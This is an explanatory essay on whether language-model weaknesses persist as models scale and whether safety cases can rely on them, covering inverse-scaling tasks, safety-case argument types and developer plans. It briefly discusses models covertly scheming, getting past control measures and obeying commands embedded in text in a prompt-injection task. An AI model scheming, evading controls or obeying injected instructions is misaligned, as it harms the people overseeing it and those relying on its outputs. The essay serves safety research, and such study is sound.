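# Which weaknesses of AI models persist under scaling, and whether safety designs can rely on them

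## What it means for a weakness to persist and for a safety design to rely on it

Most abilities of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have improved as developers built larger models and trained them on more text, but some weaknesses have hardly changed. Mathematics and software currently show this contrast. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) puts the proof's length at 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Yet coding agents built on Claude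 and its competitors still write programs that get worse as the agents extend them. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) found complexity building up in a few oversized functions in 77% of runs.

The proof has something of the same trait. The two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in it, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as almost unreadable, with an unreleased companion paper of about 60,000 pages. Alpöge wrote, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". This hardly matters for a Lean proof, since a checker accepts a valid argument at any length. But a program that somebody will have to extend must be well organised as well as produce correct output, and no checker can determine whether it is well organised.

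This unevenness matters for safety because some arguments for releasing a model rely on what the model cannot do. Such an argument may hold for years if the inability lasts, but if the next release removes the inability, the argument fails, perhaps before anyone notices. A claim that an inability lasts is ambiguous, though, unless it specifies what is being scaled.

### Four meanings of scale

Researchers use the word "scale" for several quantities that often, but not always, rise together. Model size is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Training scale covers the amount of text a model learns from and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, mostly to write longer reasoning. A model generation is one of a developer's successive releases, such as Claude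 Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. Generations differ in training method and tools as well as size, and a new release can be smaller than the one it replaces.

Models of very different sizes can use similar amounts of training compute. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists two older DeepMind models, Gopher with 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla with 70 billion, that used 546 and 563 zettaFLOPs of training compute respectively (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ operations). If a weakness were worse in Gopher, it would look like a product of scale on a chart plotted against model size, but like a difference between two models of about the same scale on a chart plotted against training compute.

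In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) deal with this by using "larger" to mean more training compute, whether from more parameters or more data. They also warn that comparing different model families by compute can mislead, because each family has its own ratio of model size to training data. For one series of Anthropic models, they varied only the amount of training by testing the same model at points from 33.6 million to 400 billion training tokens (word fragments).

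Test-time compute can change one quality of a model's work without changing another. The public leaderboard for the same software benchmark, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, lists one run of Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort and one at extra-high effort, settings that control how much work the model puts into an answer. The average cost per step rose from $0.99 at medium effort to $4.17 at extra-high effort. Structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions, improved clearly, falling from 0.70 to 0.50. But the number of steps on which the program passed all its tests went from 28 to 25 out of 196, a difference too small to be meaningful.

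There is no reason to expect a trend along one axis to hold along another, because each axis changes something different. Suppose a model makes a certain logical slip because people often make it in the text the model learned from. A bigger model trained on the same text may reproduce the slip more faithfully, so performance falls with size. The developer's next generation may be no larger but avoid the slip altogether because of extra training aimed at it. Or suppose a model fails because it has to answer at once, without working through intermediate steps. More parameters may help little, while a few hundred words of written reasoning could be enough. A claim that a weakness persists under scaling is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the axis and the range over which the weakness was measured.

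### The shapes a trend can take

Once the axis is fixed, the simplest way to describe a trend is by its shape. In positive scaling, performance improves as scale increases. In flat scaling, it shows no clear change. In inverse scaling, it gets worse, and in U-shaped scaling, it gets worse at first and then recovers in larger models. The scores below are invented percentages of correct answers for models A to D, which belong to one family and each have ten times the training compute of the one before.

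| Shape | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 35 | 48 | 63 | 79 |
| Flat | 41 | 43 | 40 | 42 |
| Inverse | 62 | 55 | 47 | 38 |
| U-shaped | 54 | 43 | 37 | 66 |

In the first three columns, the inverse row and the U-shaped row show the same trend, so a reader could not tell from them which row changes direction at model D. Performance can also improve up to a certain scale and then decline. McKenzie and colleagues call this inverted-U scaling and found it on one of their own tasks. They conclude that even the direction of a trend in smaller models may not hold in larger ones.

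Whether a score shows "no clear change", as the definition of flat scaling requires, depends on how much the score varies by chance. A test with 36 questions can miss an improvement that a test with 2,000 would show. A flat average can also hide changes on individual questions that offset each other. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports how three small models, trained on the same text but different in size, performed on sample questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. As size increased, performance rose and then fell on samples from the easiest of ten difficulty groups, but fell and then rose on samples from the hardest. If a test had enough questions of both sorts, the total score might barely move even though the models were changing on nearly every question.

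### Tests that are too hard or too easy

A test can show a change in ability only within the range it measures. Below that range, every model scores near zero, or near chance on a multiple-choice test. Above it, every model scores near 100%. Statisticians call these floor and ceiling effects. In both cases, the test's limits keep scores flat even if ability changes.

Three successive Claude releases, Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, show both effects. The leaderboard *SvelteBench Visualization* puts all three at 100% on a small coding test for the web framework Svelte, along with 36 other models. Orlanski and colleagues gave the same three models 36 much longer problems, in each of which an agent builds a program and then extends it several times. None of the three got a single problem right from start to finish. Neither score changes from release to release, but a more forgiving count from the second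 experiment does. The agent got at least one step fully right on 9 problems with Opus 4.5, 10 with Opus 4.6 and 13 with Opus 4.7.

If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model's score can stay at zero while the model goes from completing two steps to completing eight, then rise sharply with a little more progress. This is a good reason to check partial scores before concluding that an ability isn't improving.

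Faulty tests also make it harder to tell whether a weakness persists. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a general problem in which test questions leak into the text that models train on and answer keys contain errors. It presents SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test that OpenAI released in August 2024 and retired in February 2026, as the most visible case. Leaked questions can hide a weakness by raising scores without any gain in ability. If one answer in ten in the key is wrong, a model that has mastered the subject scores only about 90%, and an observer may mistake the missing tenth for a persistent weakness.

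A claim that a weakness persists means little unless the score stays flat or falls along a named axis, the test leaves room for the score to move in either direction, and the range tested is wide enough for a recovery to appear. Many reported weaknesses meet only some of these conditions.

### Weaknesses that a safety argument rests on

A relied-on weakness is a model weakness whose disappearance would make a safety argument fail. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot do some particular thing. Most weaknesses play no part in safety arguments. If models learned to round numbers correctly, no developer would have to withdraw a product.

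Such arguments increasingly take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls an argument that the model is unable to cause the harm at all an inability argument. One company's safety case can rely on a weakness that another's does not use. A developer is relying on a weakness, even if it never says so, when the conclusion would no longer hold without that weakness. For example, a developer might claim that its model could not write the software needed for a large fraud, and also that staff review every program before it runs. The second claim may be enough on its own, in which case the safety case does not rely on the weakness.

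Only some weaknesses could be useful to a safety design. A model's inability to complete a harmful task gives people some protection from that harm while the inability lasts. Other weaknesses merely make a model unreliable. For example, one task in McKenzie and colleagues' collection asks a model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a typing error, and larger models more often fail by correcting the error. This failure protects nobody, inconveniences anyone who needs an exact copy, and could cause harm in a legal or medical record.

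A single weakness can also be both harmful and protective. If a model's code gets worse each time the model extends it, that costs every business that uses the model to maintain its software money, but it might also keep the model from building and running the large systems that certain harms would require. Fixing the weakness would help those businesses and remove that protection. Developers who sell coding tools are under commercial pressure to fix it, so it is a risky weakness for a safety design to rely on.

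The cautious assumption about a weakness depends on whether it threatens safety or supports it. A hospital worried about unreliable software should assume the weakness is present until someone shows it is gone. But if a safety case relies on that weakness, the regulator reading it should assume the weakness may be gone unless there is evidence that it remains.

### Three inferences behind any reliance

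A developer starts with a test result showing that a particular model, prompted in a particular way, failed certain tasks. To conclude from this that people will be safe from a given harm for some time to come, the developer must make three inferences. Clymer and colleagues build a version of each into the premises of an inability argument.

One inference is that a model that fails a test would also fail at the real task. Say a developer asks a model to build and maintain a program of 50,000 lines, and the model fails. The developer concludes that it could not supply the software for a large fraud. That follows only if the fraud needs a program of that size. If 500 lines would do, the test result is accurate but doesn't show that the model couldn't write them. Cases like this, in which the test is harder than the harmful task, are the dangerous ones for a safety argument. Test results can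 also mislead in the other direction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its own index of AI capabilities, so benchmark scores overstated how well the models would do at that work.

A weakness can also persist in ordinary use but disappear under the best elicitation, meaning the most that a determined person could get out of the model with better prompts, tools, extra compute or further training. Wei and colleagues tested whether Google's PaLM models could conclude that P is false from "if P then Q" and the fact that Q is false. Under the standard prompt, the largest model, with 540 billion parameters, did about as badly as the smallest or worse. When the prompt included one solved example with its reasoning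 written out, models of every size became almost perfect without any retraining. The low scores were specific to one way of prompting, so a safety argument based on them would have failed as soon as a user found a better prompt.

The remaining inference is from today's model to later ones. A firm might approve a model in January, for a year, because it failed a test of some dangerous skill. If the supplier replaces that model in June with a newer release under the same product name, the firm's evidence is about a system it no longer runs. Flat or falling scores across several past models are only limited evidence that the next one will lack the skill, as the U-shaped row in the table shows. Clymer and colleagues tie the claim of inability to a deployment window, a fixed period after which the developer has to make the case again. They also require that the model remain unable throughout that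 period, whatever it learns and however it is modified.

If any one of the three inferences is mistaken, the conclusion no longer follows. If each has a 90% chance of being sound and they are independent, the whole argument has about a 73% chance. We also shouldn't expect the usual mistakes to cancel out, because using a test harder than the real task, putting too little effort into elicitation, and relying on a result from last year's model all make the danger look smaller than it is.

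## Three views on relying on model weaknesses

Researchers and developers disagree about whether a safety design should make these inferences. On the lasting-limits view, some limits of language models are permanent, so a design can rely on them. On the temporary-weakness view, every weakness will probably end, so a design can't rely on any of them. On the limited-use view, a developer can rely on a weakness for a fixed period, as long as somebody keeps measuring it and a replacement safeguard is ready. Few authors hold any one view in full. Most supply a premise or two, and Google DeepMind's safety plan contains parts of two views.

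### The lasting-limits view

Part of the case is mathematical. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that five failings of language models follow from the theory of computation and information, and that better engineering will not remove them. The five are stating falsehoods fluently (hallucination), using only part of a long input, continuing familiar patterns instead of reasoning, getting confused by noise in retrieved documents, and giving text too much weight over images. The paper offers a proof that hallucination is inevitable and concludes that "LLM failures scale with capability". It argues that adding parameters and data helps up to a point, then helps little, and cannot help at all on some problems.

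Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that the limit comes from the task. A prompt often leaves out something that decides what the right answer is, and no model can recover information that its input lacks. Every task therefore has a reliability ceiling, the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can settle, and no increase in model size, data or compute raises it. If the missing information exists, as when a diagnosis needs one more medical test, extra context or a tool can supply it. When correctness depends on taste, as in creative writing, the remaining uncertainty is permanent. Benchmark results roughly fit this pattern. On mathematics tests where the leading models' scores have bunched together, the best scores are nearly perfect, while on most writing tests the scores have bunched together well below the maximum.

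Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) claim in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is "a growing chasm" between AI systems' performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and their performance on open-ended ones. Their evaluation project, CRUX, gives AI agents long and messy assignments, including open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

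Someone could base a safety argument on these findings as follows. The most damaging projects take weeks of judgement in unfamiliar situations, without feedback on whether each step is right. If models stay unreliable at such work, they will be unable to carry out those projects, even if they can prove many theorems. An argument based on a mathematical limit would also not need to be redone each time a developer released a new model.

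But Mohsin and colleagues and Majumdar, who derive the limits, do not draw this conclusion. They treat the limits as a problem for people who want to use the models, and both discuss ways to reduce the damage, such as retrieving relevant documents. The idea that a limit can support a safety argument comes from other work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an "intrinsic argument" among its templates, with the example claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". That is as strong as an inability claim can be. Yet one of the template's examples of an inherent limit is a model's trained refusal to give disallowed instructions, which is weak evidence of what the model is able to do.

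A developer can also create a limit on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends research on restricting the autonomy, generality or intelligence of systems that perform safety-critical functions. One method is to make a text model less knowledgeable about biological hazards, although this also rules out some legitimate uses of that knowledge. Such a limit has two advantages over a weakness that testers happen to find. The developer knows why it is there, and nobody at the company is trying to remove it. It still needs testing, because the method may have removed less knowledge or ability than the developer intended.

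Kapoor and colleagues hold this view only in part. They don't propose any safety design that relies on model weaknesses. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, and they want society's resilience to become central to managing the risks. They emphasise bottlenecks in how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

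A growing gap is also weaker evidence of a lasting weakness than it sounds. Suppose models improve from 40% to 95% on verifiable tasks and from 10% to 30% on open-ended ones (invented figures). The gap has more than doubled, from 30 points to 65, but success on open-ended tasks has tripled. A safety argument that needed models to fail at open-ended tasks would be weaker than before, even though the gap had grown.

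### The temporary-weakness view

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* made the opposite empirical claim, that every capability the company can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, has followed the same curve, which has not yet bent. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer can't give a clear specification, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic suspects that "research taste", the ability to choose which problems matter and which results to trust, may follow the same pattern as explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, which models failed at for a time and then became good at.

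This can be consistent with the claim of a growing chasm, because the two groups measured different things. Anthropic studied coding sessions inside the company and had another Claude model judge whether each session had succeeded without corrections. The CRUX reviewers were human experts who assessed entire research papers. A model could become much better at resolving vague requests from engineers, who can step in when it goes wrong, and still be unable to produce a publishable paper by itself.

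In another Anthropic experiment, the results depended heavily on which decisions were tested. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. The best model of November 2025 proposed a better step than the human 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. So models' research judgement is improving, but good human decisions are still hard for them to beat. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods and architectures can produce good research judgement. It also describes a scenario in which the trend stalls, though it considers this unlikely.

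Google DeepMind makes the ending of weaknesses a planning assumption. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assume that there is "no human ceiling", meaning that AI capabilities will not stop advancing once they match those of the most capable humans. They give three reasons:

- AI systems already outperform everyone at some tasks. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2882. A difference that large corresponds to an expected win rate of 98.8%.
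- Developers are moving from systems built for one task towards general ones, so the authors expect superhuman performance on more and more tasks.
- The authors looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at human level and found none. They describe this evidence as "somewhat anecdotal".

The assumption is compatible with the mathematical limits, since it only rules out a ceiling at human level. Majumdar's ceiling applies equally to a person who sees only the prompt, so a model could be better than every human at a task and still not be perfectly reliable. For safety, human level is usually the more important threshold. Skilled people can already commit large frauds or break into computer networks, so a model that matched them would be dangerous even if it made mistakes. Shah and colleagues therefore avoid relying purely on human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems and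 plan to use AI to help supervise them.

They also consider what would happen if they were wrong and progress slowed sharply. Much of their research would lose its relevance, but there would also be much less danger, so their approach would "fail relatively gracefully". By contrast, if a design depends on a weakness that ends unexpectedly, the safeguard disappears just as the model becomes more dangerous. This asymmetry is the best argument for the temporary-weakness view, because it does not require predicting when, or even whether, a given weakness will end. A moderate chance that it will end is enough reason not to rely on it, provided that the harm would be severe and another safeguard is practical.

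A weakness can also disappear for most users without any advance at the frontier. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. Suppose a model can do some dangerous task only with an enormous amount of test-time compute. Very few people could pay for that now, but the protection would shrink every year even if nobody trained a better model. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, are less certain about the frontier itself, and think it may "equally" be the case that the current approach to AI reaches its natural limits by the end of the decade.

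People who study safety cases share this expectation, and so they think developers will come to rely less on arguments that a model is unable to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues predict that developers will move through four kinds of argument as models become more powerful. They will first argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, then that control measures would prevent it, then that the model reliably behaves well although it could do harm, and eventually that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for its safety. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, likewise doubt that inability arguments will be the main focus of safety cases in the long run, because if capabilities keep advancing, systems will eventually cross the thresholds at which those capabilities become dangerous.

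None of the three views forbids developers from relying on a model weakness today. Anthropic reports a trend, Google DeepMind states an assumption, and the safety-case paper makes a forecast. The rule that a safety design must never depend on a weakness is stricter than any of these views, and it is hard to follow in practice.

### The limited-use view

Most developers already rely on weaknesses. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which concerns the risk that a model covertly pursues its own aims, describes inability arguments as the core of safety cases until then. Buhl and colleagues expect these arguments to become less important but still recommend starting with them, since developers can already make reasonable ones. The alternatives are less mature. Developers have many tests for dangerous capabilities, though these are flawed. Buhl and colleagues found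 no well-established methods for showing that a highly capable model will stay under control or behave well, and nobody had tried such arguments under real conditions. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would apply to very powerful systems, and none received full marks on all three.

Control arguments also rely on a weakness, in Clymer and colleagues' account. They let a developer admit that the model could do harm, but they require that the model and its users be incapable of getting past the controls. A design that relied on no weakness would have to depend on the model behaving well or on what AI advisers say. Clymer and colleagues expect the leading arguments for good behaviour to require fundamental research advances, and an AI adviser is only as credible as the argument that it is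 trustworthy.

The limited-use view treats refusing entirely to rely on model weaknesses as unrealistic, because a developer who refused would have to stop releasing models or release them with an argument that had even less evidence behind it. Buhl and colleagues accept the first option for sufficiently advanced systems, which they don't want deployed until someone can produce an adequate safety case. But they thought it plausible that tests of dangerous capabilities gave adequate evidence for the models of 2024. Someone who believes that current models are already too dangerous to release would reject that judgement and see a pause as a realistic alternative.

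Shah and colleagues show how a developer can rely on weaknesses it expects to end. To prevent misuse, they test whether a model is capable of causing severe harm, and introduce mitigations only if it is. They would forecast when a model will reach a dangerous threshold, so that the mitigations can be ready by then. They also put off work on "goal drift", the possibility that a model's aims change as it reasons and learns during use, because current models are much worse at learning during use than such a change would require. They suggest that models may have this weakness because current architectures give up some capacity for long sequential reasoning in exchange for faster training. Because the weakness may not last, they want developers to keep monitoring how well models learn during use.

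*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a trial safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5, to write software for its robots. The case started from a published Google DeepMind argument that the model lacks the stealth and situational awareness it would need for harmful scheming. Barrett and colleagues kept this argument only to add confidence. The case relies mainly on monitoring the code and on robots designed to withstand harmful code that gets through. The safety claim covers three months, and a change of model requires a new validation.

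The inability argument held up poorly. An earlier review had found that the proxy tasks were only weak evidence that the model lacked the two abilities. On two of the five stealth tasks, the comparison between the model and humans went against the argument. Barrett and colleagues note that many of the objections they collected would be fatal to an inability argument on its own but matter less when the safety case relies mostly on controls, and they plan to delete the inability branch. The replacement is unfinished because nobody has yet gathered the evidence for the new controls. This does no harm in a trial with a fictional company, where the decision became whether to keep investing in the safety case. A real company in the same position would have lost confidence in its old safeguard before testing the new one. To prevent this, the limited-use view requires the replacement at the start.

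### Where the views disagree

The views differ on four questions. No author answers all four. Where a view's holders have not addressed a question, the entry in the table is inferred from their reasoning.

| Question | Lasting limits | Temporary weakness | Limited use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do recorded weaknesses last? | Some do, however large models become | Most end within a few model generations | Some last for years, but it is hard to know in advance which |
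| What causes them? | The task itself, the theory of computation, or the basic design of the models | Too little compute, training or elicitation | Different things, and the cause affects how long it is reasonable to rely on the weakness |
| Do they block the harm? | Yes, if the harm requires long, open-ended work | Rarely, and not for long | Sometimes, for a particular harm in a particular setting |
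| Does their end give warning? | The deepest limits never end | Perhaps, but not enough to depend on | Yes, if developers test often enough to bring in the replacement |

Some of the disagreement about whether weaknesses last comes from measuring different things. Mohsin and colleagues and Majumdar focus mainly on model size and training data, while Anthropic compares successive model generations. Both sides could be right about what they measure, but a safety argument that relied on a weakness would still fail if the next generation lacked it. Open-ended evaluations offer a better test of the views, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly with improved models and harnesses. The lasting-limits view would gain support if expert reviewers kept rejecting the agents' papers through several generations while scores on verifiable tasks continued to rise, and it would lose its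 best current example if reviewers started accepting them.

The cause of a weakness determines what would remove it. If models fail for lack of elicitation, a better prompt may be enough, as it was for the logic problems that Wei and colleagues gave to PaLM. Majumdar's work suggests that models can also fail because the prompt lacks some piece of information, which no amount of training can replace but a search tool may supply in seconds. Such a weakness would look permanent on a chart of performance against model size, but it would end once a developer connected the tool. Knowing the cause therefore matters most for the limited-use view. Designers who refuse to rely on any weakness don't need to explain them, and the proof of a limit already explains it.

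The mathematical results give the lasting-limits view the least support on the question of harm. A proof that every model gets some questions wrong does not show that a criminal would need the answers to any of those questions. Majumdar puts code with a complete specification among the tasks that have no ceiling below perfect reliability, and much harmful software could be specified completely. Some harms also don't require reliability. A fraudster who sends a thousand messages can profit if three of them work. The lasting-limits view is more plausible for harms in which one mistake ruins the whole attempt, or which require a model to manage a large project for months. On the temporary-weakness view, even these barriers will fail, because people can take over the parts that a model does badly.

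Shah and colleagues rely on "approximate continuity" for warning that a weakness is ending. They expect no large jumps in general capabilities as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase gradually. They make no assumption about how quickly this happens in calendar time, since AI could speed up AI research. A weakness could thus end gradually relative to compute and still end within a few months. That is compatible with the temporary-weakness view, but the limited-use view works only if there is enough time to put the replacement in place. The 50-point rise that Anthropic reported on open-ended coding tasks took six months. At an even pace, that would be 25 points in three months, the length of the window that Barrett and colleagues used. If the replacement took a year to build, a company that waited for its tests to show improvement would start too late.

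## Inverse scaling: tasks on which more scale made models worse

Inverse scaling, where scores fall as models grow, looks like the most durable kind of weakness, because larger models should do even worse if the trend continues. Researchers began collecting cases in earnest in 2022, and developers have released several generations of models since then, so we can check whether these weaknesses lasted.

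### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Before 2022 researchers had only scattered examples of inverse scaling. On TruthfulQA, a set of more than 800 questions that people often get wrong because of a false belief, larger models generally gave fewer correct answers than smaller ones. Ameya Prabhu and his colleagues struggled to find more cases, so they opened the search to the public, as Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* recounts. Their contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, offered prizes of up to $100,000. The organisers published the results in 2023 (McKenzie et al.).

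Each entrant submitted at least 300 test questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes did on it. The organisers then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to catch datasets that showed inverse scaling only because of a quirk of GPT-3. An answer key that marks right answers as wrong can also produce inverse scaling, so paid workers answered a sample of questions from each winning task. They agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time.

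The contest drew 99 entries over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes and none won a higher prize, mainly because no entry made a strong enough case that failure would have serious real-world consequences. The eleven tasks show that inverse scaling occurs in models from several developers, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, because entrants looked for tasks on which larger models scored lower and the organisers kept the clearest examples.

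### Four ways to a wrong answer

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by four likely causes. Four tasks involve what they call a strong prior, in which text that appeared often in training influences the model more than the instructions in the prompt do. In Memo Trap, the prompt contains an instruction to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The test compares the probabilities the model gives to "heavy" and "fonder", and counts the more likely word as the model's answer.

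Suppose a small model that has barely learned the proverb gives "heavy" a 2% chance, perhaps because the word appeared shortly before, and "fonder" 1% (all percentages here are invented). It gets the question right. A larger model that has learned the proverb thoroughly might give "heavy" 4% and "fonder" 90%. The right word is now twice as likely, but the model gets the question wrong. In most of the model series in the contest, accuracy on Memo Trap fell with every increase in scale. Another task in this group redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit.

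Models can also learn people's mistakes, which McKenzie and colleagues call unwanted imitation. Modus Tollens is the only winning task they give as an example. One of its questions says that if John has a pet, then he has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. It then asks whether it is correct to conclude that John doesn't have a pet. The conclusion is correct, but people often get this kind of inference wrong, and larger models may have learned the error from them.

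Accuracy on the Modus Tollens task fell from nearly 100% in small models to nearly 0% in large ones. Neither figure is a good measure of logical ability, because the right answer to every question in the dataset is "Yes". A small model that answers "Yes" regardless of the question will score 100% without doing any logic. On a test with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers, the same model would score 50%, and the fall would look much smaller.

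Unwanted imitation can also slow an improvement without reversing it. McKenzie and colleagues cite an earlier study of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, in which larger versions wrote more correct code even when the prompt contained subtle bugs. But the gap in correctness between buggy and clean prompts widened with model size, presumably because buggy code on the internet tends to appear alongside more buggy code.

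Four other tasks contain an easier question that models can answer instead of the real one. In NeQA, models must complete "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog" or "pigeon". A model that connects beagles with dogs but misses the "not" will choose "dog". A very small model may not even make that connection, in which case it guesses and gets half the questions right. In Sig Figs, models must round a number to two significant digits, and the wrong option is the same number rounded to two decimal places.

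The last two tasks mislead models with solved examples that are correct but share an accidental pattern. Hindsight Neglect shows ten bets and whether each was a good decision. In all ten, the people who made good bets won and the people who made bad bets lost. In the final question, David makes a bad bet and wins. He had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, so his expected result was 0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50, a loss of $46.70. A model that has learned from the examples to judge bets by their outcomes will wrongly answer that he made a good decision.

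### What happened on larger models

Wei and colleagues ran all eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Under the contest's own prompts, performance kept getting worse with scale on only four tasks. On six it was U-shaped, falling and then rising, and on one it improved throughout.

| Task | What the model has to do | Proposed cause | Trend on PaLM |
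|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence with its errors | Strong prior | U-shaped (disputed) |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quote with a different word | Strong prior | U-shaped (disputed) |
| Redefine | Use a familiar symbol in a new sense | Strong prior | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection | Copy or capitalise text without obeying a command inside it | Strong prior | Inverse |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid inference | Unwanted imitation | U-shaped |
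| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern on request | Easier task inside | Inverse |
| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | Easier task inside | U-shaped (disputed) |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Easier task inside | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | Easier task inside | Inverse |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, whatever the outcome | Misleading examples | U-shaped |
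| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after many examples with one answer | Misleading examples | Positive |

McKenzie and colleagues object that larger PaLM models still did worse than small ones on three of the six U-shaped tasks. Wei and colleagues don't deny this, and they add that some of the best scores were near or below chance. The two teams agree about the data but disagree about how much recovery should count. The upturn alone undermines a safety argument that relies on a weakness, because it removes the reason to expect the next model to do even worse. A user who needs the model to do the task still has to wait for a full recovery.

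Wei and colleagues suggest that performance falls and then rises with scale because each of the eleven tasks contains a distractor task, an easier problem whose solution gives the wrong answer to the real one. On their account, small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor and do the real task.

This can produce a U-shaped curve. On a test with two options, let *t* be the share of questions on which a model does the real task and *d* the share on which it does the distractor and so answers wrongly. It guesses on the rest and gets half of those right. Its accuracy is *t* + ½(1 − *t* − *d*), which simplifies to ½ + ½(*t* − *d*). With invented numbers, a small model with *t* and *d* both at zero scores 50%, a medium model with *t* = 10% and *d* = 60% scores 25%, and a large model with *t* = 70% and *d* =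 20% scores 75%. On this account, a model's score can fall while its ability to do the real task grows, as happens here between the small and medium models.

Wei and colleagues call their explanation speculative, and they did not measure how well the models did the distractor tasks on their own, but the effect of examples fits it. A solved example shows which task is intended, so it should help a model that can do both. When the prompt included one, none of the four remaining tasks still showed inverse scaling. Performance became U-shaped on three and flat on Redefine, and the largest model improved on all four. The recovery was often incomplete, since on six of the ten tasks with a U-shaped or flat trend, the largest model was at best slightly better than the smallest.

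Adding written reasoning to the example helped more. Accuracy rose with model size on Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA and Redefine, though on Redefine partly because reasoning made the smaller models worse. Memo Trap scores also improved in all but the smallest model, with a slight drop at the largest size. These gains required very little, but somebody had to write a suitable example for each task.

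### The opposite reversal

On the Prompt Injection task, models improved with scale up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute, then got worse. The task asks a model to repeat or capitalise several sentences, the last of which contains a command, without following any instructions in them. Models improved at first as they learned to copy text. The later decline came because they had also become better at following instructions, including the one they were supposed to copy. The test scored probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, so part of the decline could come from models growing more confident in mistakes they already made.

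McKenzie and colleagues thought this kind of weakness was especially likely to persist, since standard training doesn't separate instructions from the text a model is working on. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) supports this view with a test of whether models ignore stray instructions in reference material. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the pass rate without written reasoning fell from about 66% at 0.6 billion parameters to about 38% at 235 billion. Turning reasoning on lowered the scores of models with up to about 32 billion parameters. These results come from a single family, whose largest model differs from the small ones in architecture as well as size, but they are still a clear case of inverse scaling more than three years after the contest. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports other cases in models that interpret images.

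Most of the other prize tasks have become easier for newer models. GPT-4, released in 2023, was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra and did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM's performance had declined. The exception was Memo Trap, on which GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ran nine of the eleven tasks on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. All three models stayed above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on the betting and algebra tasks. Memo Trap was still a problem for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy dropped when it used extended reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all three and are likely to do at least as well on the tasks where scores were already nearly perfect.

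### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

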